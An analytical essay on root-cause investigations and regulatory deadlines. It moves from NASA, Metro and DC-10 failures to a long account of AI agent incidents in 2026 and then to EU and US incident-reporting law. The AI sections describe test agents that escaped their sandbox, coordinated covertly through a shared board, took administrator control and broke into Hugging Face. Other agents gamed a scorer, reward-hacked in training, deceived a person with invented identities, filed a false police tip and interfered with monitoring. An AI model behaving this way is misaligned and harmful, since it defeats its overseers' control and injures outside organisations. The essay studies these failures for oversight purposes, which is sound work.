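Many investigations never start because nobody thinks there is anything to explain. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind this the *normalization of deviance*. People see equipment behave unexpectedly, decide it is safe to continue, and come to treat the behaviour as normal because nothing terrible happens.

Vaughan's main example is NASA's space shuttle. Hot gas had been eroding O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, for years before it destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. Foam had also been breaking off the fuel tank for years before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. *System Effects* explains why engineers who knew about both problems kept approving launches. After a flight with damage, the next flight often had less or none, so they thought they had fixed the problem. When they saw damage outside the range they had come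 to accept, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. And when damage became frequent, they took this to mean that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

Engineers added heat-resistant putty to protect the space shuttle's O-rings, and their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the *Challenger* disaster. The engineers were making the waiting-time mistake. If seal damage had appeared at random on one flight in three, the next flight would have had a two-in-three chance of no damage even after a useless repair.

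Production pressure made the problem worse. Vaughan points out that NASA always halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay them to analyse an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

Metro made a similar judgement about its wheels. The manager of the 7000-series programme told the NTSB that wheel movement belonged among "small or infrequent reliability issues". Metro kept a "Hot Issues" list for parts with high failure rates, but had no fixed criterion for adding a part. The manager considered wheel movement very important but left it off the list, mainly because cases were rare. Within two weeks of the derailment, a check of all 748 cars found 20 more bad wheelsets.

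Vaughan's account only partly fits Metro. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, and the problem was how they judged the risk. At Metro, nobody outside the railcar office knew that the new cars' wheels were moving, so better communication might have helped there, though it would have done little for NASA.

A regulator issues a dated root-cause order after an incident, which is too late for this problem. A standing rule could start the deadline running earlier, for instance when the same unexplained failure happens twice. Metro would have reached that point in 2017. Counting failures is safer than judging their significance. Staff at Davis-Besse used such a judgement to avoid a root-cause analysis of the acid on the reactor head. But a count can require many investigations, as the English hospital with 44 pressure ulcer reports found, so the rule would have to apply only to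 parts or functions whose failure could kill someone.

Better data alone may not be enough. NASA set up trend analysis after *Challenger* and recorded its anomalies, but it still lost *Columbia*. Under Metro's safety plan from December 2020, departments were already supposed to analyse and share failure trends, but the railcar office did not do this for the wheels.

### Who can check the answer

Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way NASA's organisation hid the seriousness of the problem from its overseers, even though nobody was concealing it. Before each launch, the engineers' risk assessments went through four levels of review, but the people at the top depended on analysis from the project teams at the bottom. The agency's own safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for funding and could not run tests to challenge its conclusions. An outside panel was independent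 but inspected only at long intervals.

A company regulator can end up in the same position. The FAA relied partly on one nail test with an unrealistic set-up when it certified the 787's battery. NHTSA did better with Takata because it paid for its own tests and an outside review.

A deadline can't give a regulator expertise. It may even make a lack of expertise more harmful, if a long technical report arrives on the due date and the regulator has a month to reply but no staff who understand it. The regulator can require the company to hand over raw data and samples early, so that its own experts can start work before the company's explanation arrives. It may still need a budget for tests, since even a good engineer can learn only so much from a report.

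### The argument that root causes are arbitrary

Several safety researchers doubt the assumption behind all of this, that there is a root cause to find. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer whose work shaped the field, argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying an accident's causes afterwards depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule" for ending the analysis. Every cause has its own causes, so the investigator has to stop somewhere.

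Leveson (2011), an engineer at MIT, explains in *Engineering a Safer World* why investigators stop tracing events back where they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of failure, or the first event that somebody can correct, or the evidence may run out. It is also hard to trace events back through a person's decision, which may be why investigators so often blame operators. And some explanations are more acceptable to the organisation than others. Leveson sees no firmer basis than these for separating root causes from contributing factors.

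Her best example is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed and took the control cables with it, but the pilot managed to land. Investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the same failure brought down a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

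Whether investigators call something a cause can also affect how soon it is fixed. Before a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people, earlier incidents had led to a software modification for that type of aircraft. But investigators had not called the software a cause of those incidents, so the modification was only recommended. The airline decided to wait until the computers next needed repair, and had not made the modification when the aircraft crashed.

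Sidney Dekker, another critic, goes further, arguing that small, ordinary features of normal work can slowly turn into a disaster, so it is misleading to look for a cause as large as its effect. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes both critics in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), where he defends James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. The model represents safety barriers as slices of cheese and an accident as the rare case in which the holes line up.

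Hopkins separates sufficient causes, which make an accident inevitable, from necessary ones, without which it would not have happened. Investigators need only the necessary kind, which he calls "but-for" causes. Every accident has infinitely many of these. For example, an injured worker would not have been hurt if he had stayed at home that day. Hopkins therefore recommends looking for the causes that somebody can control.

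Leveson and Hopkins disagree less than they seem to. Neither claims that an accident has one true cause. Leveson lists "the first event somebody can correct" among the arbitrary places to stop tracing causes, while Hopkins treats much the same thing as the sensible place to look. They disagree about whether choosing causes by what people can change is a weakness of an investigation or its whole purpose.

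For a regulator, Hopkins's approach is more useful because it gives the company something to prove. A company that names a but-for cause is claiming that the accident would not have happened without it, and someone can often test that claim. In the DC-10 case, if the baggage handler was the cause, a careful handler should have been able to tell when the door was not properly closed. But investigators found after Windsor that the outside handle could look closed when the door was not, and that the cockpit warning could fail too. A regulator could therefore have shown in 1972 that the manufacturer's explanation was wrong, whatever one thinks of root causes in general.

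But testing one explanation at a time does not fully answer the critics. Leveson describes the chemical plant at Bhopal, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The official explanation was that a worker had cleaned a pipe improperly. The plant had also switched off its refrigeration to save money and cut its maintenance staff in half, and its other safety equipment was out of service or too small. Leaks were routine, and managers seldom investigated them. If the worker had cleaned the pipe correctly, something else would probably have caused a similar disaster later.

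Keystone's record also partly supports the critics. The consultants' explanations may all have been correct, but they were about particular welds and pieces of pipe, and other parts of the line failed later. A regulator that wants to prevent the next failure has to ask for a broader claim, such as that the company's inspections will catch every crack deeper than a certain limit. This claim can be tested too, by digging up a sample of pipe or burst-testing a section to see what the inspections missed.

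### What makes a deadline useful

A company can always produce a plausible story by a deadline. It is most likely to do so if the regulator accepts any report that looks complete, lifts the restriction when the report arrives and cannot check it. "Poor safety culture" is then an attractive answer, because it is often partly true and no test can refute it.

A useful deadline covers work the company can finish in time, such as preserving the parts, running a named test or handing over its data. If the deadline is for an explanation, the regulator should also require the company to list other possible causes of the failure and say what result would prove its explanation wrong. JR East could have met that requirement in October 2024 while still blaming the metal fragment. It would have had to list the control panel as a possible source of the false signal, and the ministry could then have kept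 the panel out of service.

The regulator also has to accept "we don't know" as an answer. NHTSA set no fine for that answer in Takata's order, and a regulator that has imposed an interim restriction can leave it in place. The regulator also needs a later date for checking the fix, which should depend on how often the incident used to happen. For a failure that happened once a year, the check requires three years without a failure, or a test that can make the failure happen sooner.

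## AI incidents of 2026: what the developers' own investigations found

In 2026 the frontier AI developers investigated their own incidents and largely chose when to report on them. The best documented case began in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without human input. OpenAI published a detailed report 36 days after it disclosed the incident. FirstEnergy also took 36 days to produce its first report on Davis-Besse. Both reports explained the technical failure much better than the decisions of the people in charge.

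### Three warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

Agents had been getting around such limits for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training were leaving each other messages in a shared internal service by 12 May, and some had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator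 control of the shared service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents regained internet access the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

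OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alarm about OpenAI's internal systems led its responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

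### Causes at four levels

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the main model was extremely persistent, and messages from other agents drew agents away from their assigned work.

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

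(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

But an agent with an impossible task also tends to work on it for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of persistence. OpenAI could have tested this by rerunning the evaluation with only solvable tasks, or with a less persistent model, but it reports no such experiment. By late July it had locked away the main model, a sensible containment measure that also prevented its own researchers from running it.

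OpenAI also examined its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The company found that models had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, and that both habits became more common during training that contributed to the main model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got into the place where it was stored, copied it and received full credit. This explanation goes deeper than the impossible tasks, because a model with such habits could misbehave whenever a task gets difficult. OpenAI does not show how much these habits contributed to the July attack.

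The third problem was that agents meant to work separately in the test environment shared a service that could reach outside it. The fourth was oversight. OpenAI already had tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had used them mainly on internal coding, not research. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for.

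The report is weakest on management. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI does not explain why staff let the test continue in June, or who decided it was safe to restart in July. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

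California's attorney general offers one explanation in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI mistook the June activity for part of the capability test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If so, the mistake was easy to make, because staff were testing whether models could hack, and hacking would have looked like part of the test. NASA's engineers similarly came to see damage to the shuttle as expected.

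### What METR was allowed to examine

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

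METR and OpenAI differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, and Fortune (2026), describing Hugging Face's post-mortem, likewise says they wanted answers from Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the answers would have passed.

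This affects what would prevent a repeat. Hiding the answers would help against agents trying to steal them, but would do little against agents that already have them and are trying to disguise where they came from. METR's account seems more convincing because it follows the agents' messages and reasoning in detail. But there was far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR caught errors in that analysis and says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

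The missing check also makes the number of impossible tasks less certain. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, but models had produced correct answers to 78% of OpenAI's tasks. Either the creators' estimate is too high or models got some of those answers without using the intended flaw, which the scorer would not have detected.

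METR had a lot of material but little freedom to choose it. OpenAI gave it the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, and nine researchers answered its questions. METR could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from redactions it points out. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting.

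The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR considers tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and checking that the fixes address it to be part of a root-cause analysis, according to The Decoder. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. So the August report is a good independent account of the event, but the explanation of the cause still depends on OpenAI's own analysis. At Keystone, by contrast, PHMSA's investigators watched the laboratory tests on the broken pipe.

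OpenAI offered wider access in November. Inc. Russia reports that a pilot programme will let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce study experimental models, partly trained versions, training data, source code and monitoring systems. METR would have needed this kind of evidence to examine the training explanation. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

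### Anthropic revises its explanation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own cyber tests. It started on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not behave as its developer intended.

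The investigation's own evidence already pointed to a cause beyond the open internet connection. The three incidents involved different models, all with an open connection and the same false information. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't. The third, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realised that the target was real. Closing the connection would have prevented all three intrusions, but the open connection can't explain why two models continued and one stopped.

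A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures to the operational one. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The wider explanation also had to cover a new case, in which a mistaken internet connection could not be the cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. The institute responded by building tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

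Anthropic published its findings on the British case on 23 October. Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). Anthropic found it very hard to steer the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

To find out whether training could produce such behaviour, Anthropic gave a model extra training on 80 of the company's own training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated cyber tests, the resulting model broke out of its environment and attacked outside systems. Before the extra training, the model had behaved far better. Like Boeing when it forced a battery cell to fail, the researchers changed one thing and produced the failure on purpose. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause this sort of misconduct, but not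 that it caused Anthropic's real incidents, since it used a concentrated dose of flawed training. Anthropic says only that flaws in training were probably part of the cause.

In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had breached another company during a test and, like Anthropic, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Neither Anthropic nor Meta could have learned from its own records alone that the same supplier's mistake had affected both.

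### How long the companies took to notice

Most of the delay came before the developers knew anything had happened. The table counts days from the start of each incident and gives a range where only the month is known.

| Incident | Start | Developer noticed | Affected organisation told | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 days | 9 days | 46 days |
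| Anthropic's three intrusions, from the earliest | April | 85 to 114 days | 88 to 117 days | 91 to 120 days |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June | At most 101 days | 72 to 101 days | Apology in September |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | 72 days | 81 days | 83 days |

Hugging Face had found the attack itself, and OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, so this case may be less fast than it looks. In the Australian case, the government heard from OpenAI on 10 September. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. OpenAI apologised and later acknowledged the delay.

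The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed on a Philadelphia police site to have information about an unsolved murder. The site's filter marked the message as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. That gap is easy to close, but it is less clear why the model treated a false murder tip as harmless. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

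NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. Anthropic told the government's new AI task force about its incidents on 9 October, and the task force responded by demanding that developers notify those affected.

Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic's first review missed a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The batch included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find the break-in until August, and its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. TC Energy's search for bad welds at Keystone also seems to have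 missed some.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Outsiders sometimes noticed suspicious activity first. On 28 September the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack a national archive site in May and June. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce was not confident enough to attribute them to the company.

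Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, has listed 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures (about 14) gave the root cause in full. Manifold decided what counted as a full disclosure, and its list omits incidents the companies have not disclosed.

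### Tens of thousands of cases under review

There may be many more incidents that are not public. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most are not known to have caused real harm, according to an extract in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). California's lawsuit, which uses a much narrower count, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them.

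METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face took three people six days. At that rate, investigating 10,000 incidents would take 180,000 person-days, or a year's work for about 800 people, so nobody could investigate each of these cases that way. The companies have to group similar cases and study a few of each kind, much as English hospitals now do with pressure ulcers. How they group them matters, because a harmless case may have the same cause as a serious one. With so many near misses, the companies should at least be able to check sooner whether their fixes work.

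Some cases may stay unexplained, and saying so is more useful than a confident guess. In an October report on agents that had interfered with its monitoring, OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*.

### Pauses the companies set and lifted themselves

Both companies imposed interim restrictions quickly. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it saw the first signs of trouble and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

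Anthropic says it restarted internal cyber tests after adding a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run and moving high-risk tests into stronger isolation. Some training environments were to stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand. These conditions are fairly similar to Metro's plan for returning its railcars, but Metro had to satisfy its safety commission, while Anthropic set its own conditions and decided when it had met them.

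After an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause late that month, covering training and evaluation of its most advanced models. Infobae reports that California alleges the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Five days may have been enough if the new safeguards were nearly ready, but no outside body was responsible for checking. OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had safety concerns. That was a more expensive decision, and it suggests that the company's caution was at least partly genuine.

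OpenAI's most promising change is a rule for the most serious alerts from its new monitoring, which now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the Takata order, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a good reason to let the test run, but they seem to have needed one to stop it. The rule still depends on tired people following it at night, and OpenAI says it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

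In September, OpenAI also introduced a framework for publicly reporting misaligned behaviour, set itself a deadline for doing so, and published its first six reports (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Such a deadline can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure, but it does little about incidents that the company has not noticed, and those caused most of the delays in the table.

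The fixes have no such deadline. OpenAI's technical report lists changes to its networks, monitoring, training and incident response, some finished and others under way, but it doesn't give completion dates or name anyone responsible for the changes. The Joint Commission would send back a hospital's plan that left out those details.

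## What AI law now requires after an incident, and by when

OpenAI's list of fixes had no completion dates, and laws on AI incidents rarely require them. These laws mostly set deadlines for telling an authority that an incident happened. The European Union also expects a root-cause analysis, but the time limit for the final version starts only once the incident is over. US federal guidance describes a thorough investigation, but companies don't have to carry one out.

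We can compare these regimes by when the developer must tell the authority about an incident, when it must explain the cause, and whether the authority can order a correction or restrict the model.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They must report "without undue delay" (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026), but the Act doesn't set a number of days.

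A serious incident is one that leads to death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or seriously harms property. The attack on Hugging Face arguably had none of these effects. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding, so Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

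OpenAI reported its incident anyway. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day.

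The actual time limits come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises its timetable:

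- a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity
- an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved
- a final report within 60 days after that

The two-day limit applies to incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. Companies must keep the records for at least five years.

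Companies that sign the Code also promise to look for incidents, for example in the press and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report them. This could shorten the long delays in detection, since outsiders sometimes noticed the 2026 incidents first.

It is less clear how well developers had prepared for these duties. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' policies using documents up to October 2025. It found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have had internal ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, but it still missed the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

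### Sixty days after what?

A time limit that starts when an incident is resolved does not set a date for finding the cause. If OpenAI had considered the Hugging Face incident resolved on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off, its final report would have been due 60 days later, on 11 September. If the incident counts as resolved only once OpenAI knows how training produced the behaviour and has corrected it, the 60 days may not have started.

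Both readings have problems. Under the first, a company can stop the immediate danger and declare the incident resolved, but it then has only 60 days to explain an incident that may take a year to understand. Under the second, a company that never finds the cause doesn't have to file a final report.

The four-weekly updates are probably the more useful part of the timetable. A company with an unresolved incident would send about 13 of them in a year, and each one gives the AI Office a chance to ask for a particular record or test. California's refinery rule also relies on regular status reports, but it requires the investigation team to justify the extra time. Neither arrangement pushes a company to name a cause before it has found one.

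The Code also provides for a form of interim restriction. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take suitable action, such as limiting its use or withdrawing it from the market. The company makes this judgement itself, much as Anthropic decided when its own cyber tests could resume. A serious incident or a near miss can also oblige a company to review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks. The review must explain any failure to follow the framework, and the company must give the AI Office the full text of any update within five business days of completing it.

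### What the Commission can demand

Models released since August 2025 have had to comply with these rules from the start, and older ones have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its main powers are in four articles of the Act, most of which a law firm describes in a guide on Mondaq:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information, with a stated purpose and a deadline |
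| 92 | Evaluate the model itself if the company's information is insufficient |
| 93 | Require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU |
| 101 | Fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The 3% is the larger figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also impose the fine for ignoring a request under Article 91, giving a misleading answer to one, or obstructing an evaluation.

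An Article 91 request is the closest thing in AI law to an order to find a root cause by a set date, because it has a deadline and a penalty. However, its purpose is to obtain information about whether the company complies with the Act. The Commission can ask for any analysis of the cause that the company has already done. But a company that has not done one could truthfully answer that it doesn't know the cause, and the Commission probably could not use Article 91 to make it run new experiments.

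Article 93 looks more like the NRC's power over Davis-Besse, since the Commission could keep a model off the European market until it was satisfied. That would be expensive for a developer, but it would not by itself stop the developer from testing the model in California. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test OpenAI was running for its own purposes.

### The first requests for information

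Within a month, the AI Office had used Article 91 to request information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

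On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Most seem to have received questions about copyright and training data. A smaller group, which the Commission did not name, had to answer questions about safety and security.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq treats the requests to model developers as binding.

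On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the Euronews report without independently confirming it. It isn't clear whether these requests were the August letters or new ones. "Investigating" may also overstate how far the case had gone, because the Commission describes requests for information as a step before any formal investigation.

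Virkkunen has said the safety requests cover security, external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These are sensible questions, since weak isolation and weak monitoring were two of the causes given in OpenAI's own report. She did not list how training produced the behaviour, which is what the developers have explained least.

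### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the AI Office has no authority over most of the 2026 incidents, which happened while developers were training or testing models.

A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a different interpretation, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

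The Commission's reading is appealing in practice because a break-in does the same harm to an outside company whether or not the model responsible is on sale. Oddly, though, a developer's duties would begin only when its containment failed, so the AI Office could not ask about the weeks of warning signs beforehand unless the agents later escaped. A test model that broke into a company with no European business might not be covered.

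The lawyers' argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one that is already on sale and misbehaves in an internal test. Many incidents have involved released models, either alone or together with unreleased ones, so the AI Office could still have cases to pursue even if a court agreed with the lawyers in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted, when they signed the Code, that companies should assess risks before a model reaches the market.

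### Three state laws with short deadlines

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out of a test, so the binding American deadlines come from the states. Fischer and Presta give these limits:

- California's SB 53, already in force, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
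- New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours.

All three are deadlines for notification. None is a deadline for finding a cause.

How the laws define an incident matters more than whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. The agents that interfered with OpenAI's monitoring may have come closest, depending on how much risk of catastrophe their behaviour showed.

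After OpenAI discovered that its agent had got into the Medicare portal, it took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. The 72-hour limit would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The breach probably did not meet the state definition, and even if it had, the report would have gone to an American state.

The reporting duties do not let a state stop a test or hold back a model either. A state would have to go to court to do that, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Criminal law is also difficult to apply, because the main federal computer crime statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, and it is hard to say who did so when an agent acts on its own.

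### The White House demands disclosure

In October 2026 the federal government began asking developers for incident reports that no statute required. After Anthropic disclosed its false police tip and visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The group's name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

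A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply with the task force's demand. But the demand set no deadline more specific than "immediately", did not define what a company must explain, and carried no legal penalty for failing to explain it.

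In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of internal controls and audits. The accord is self-regulation, so a company that violated it would not be breaking a reporting law.

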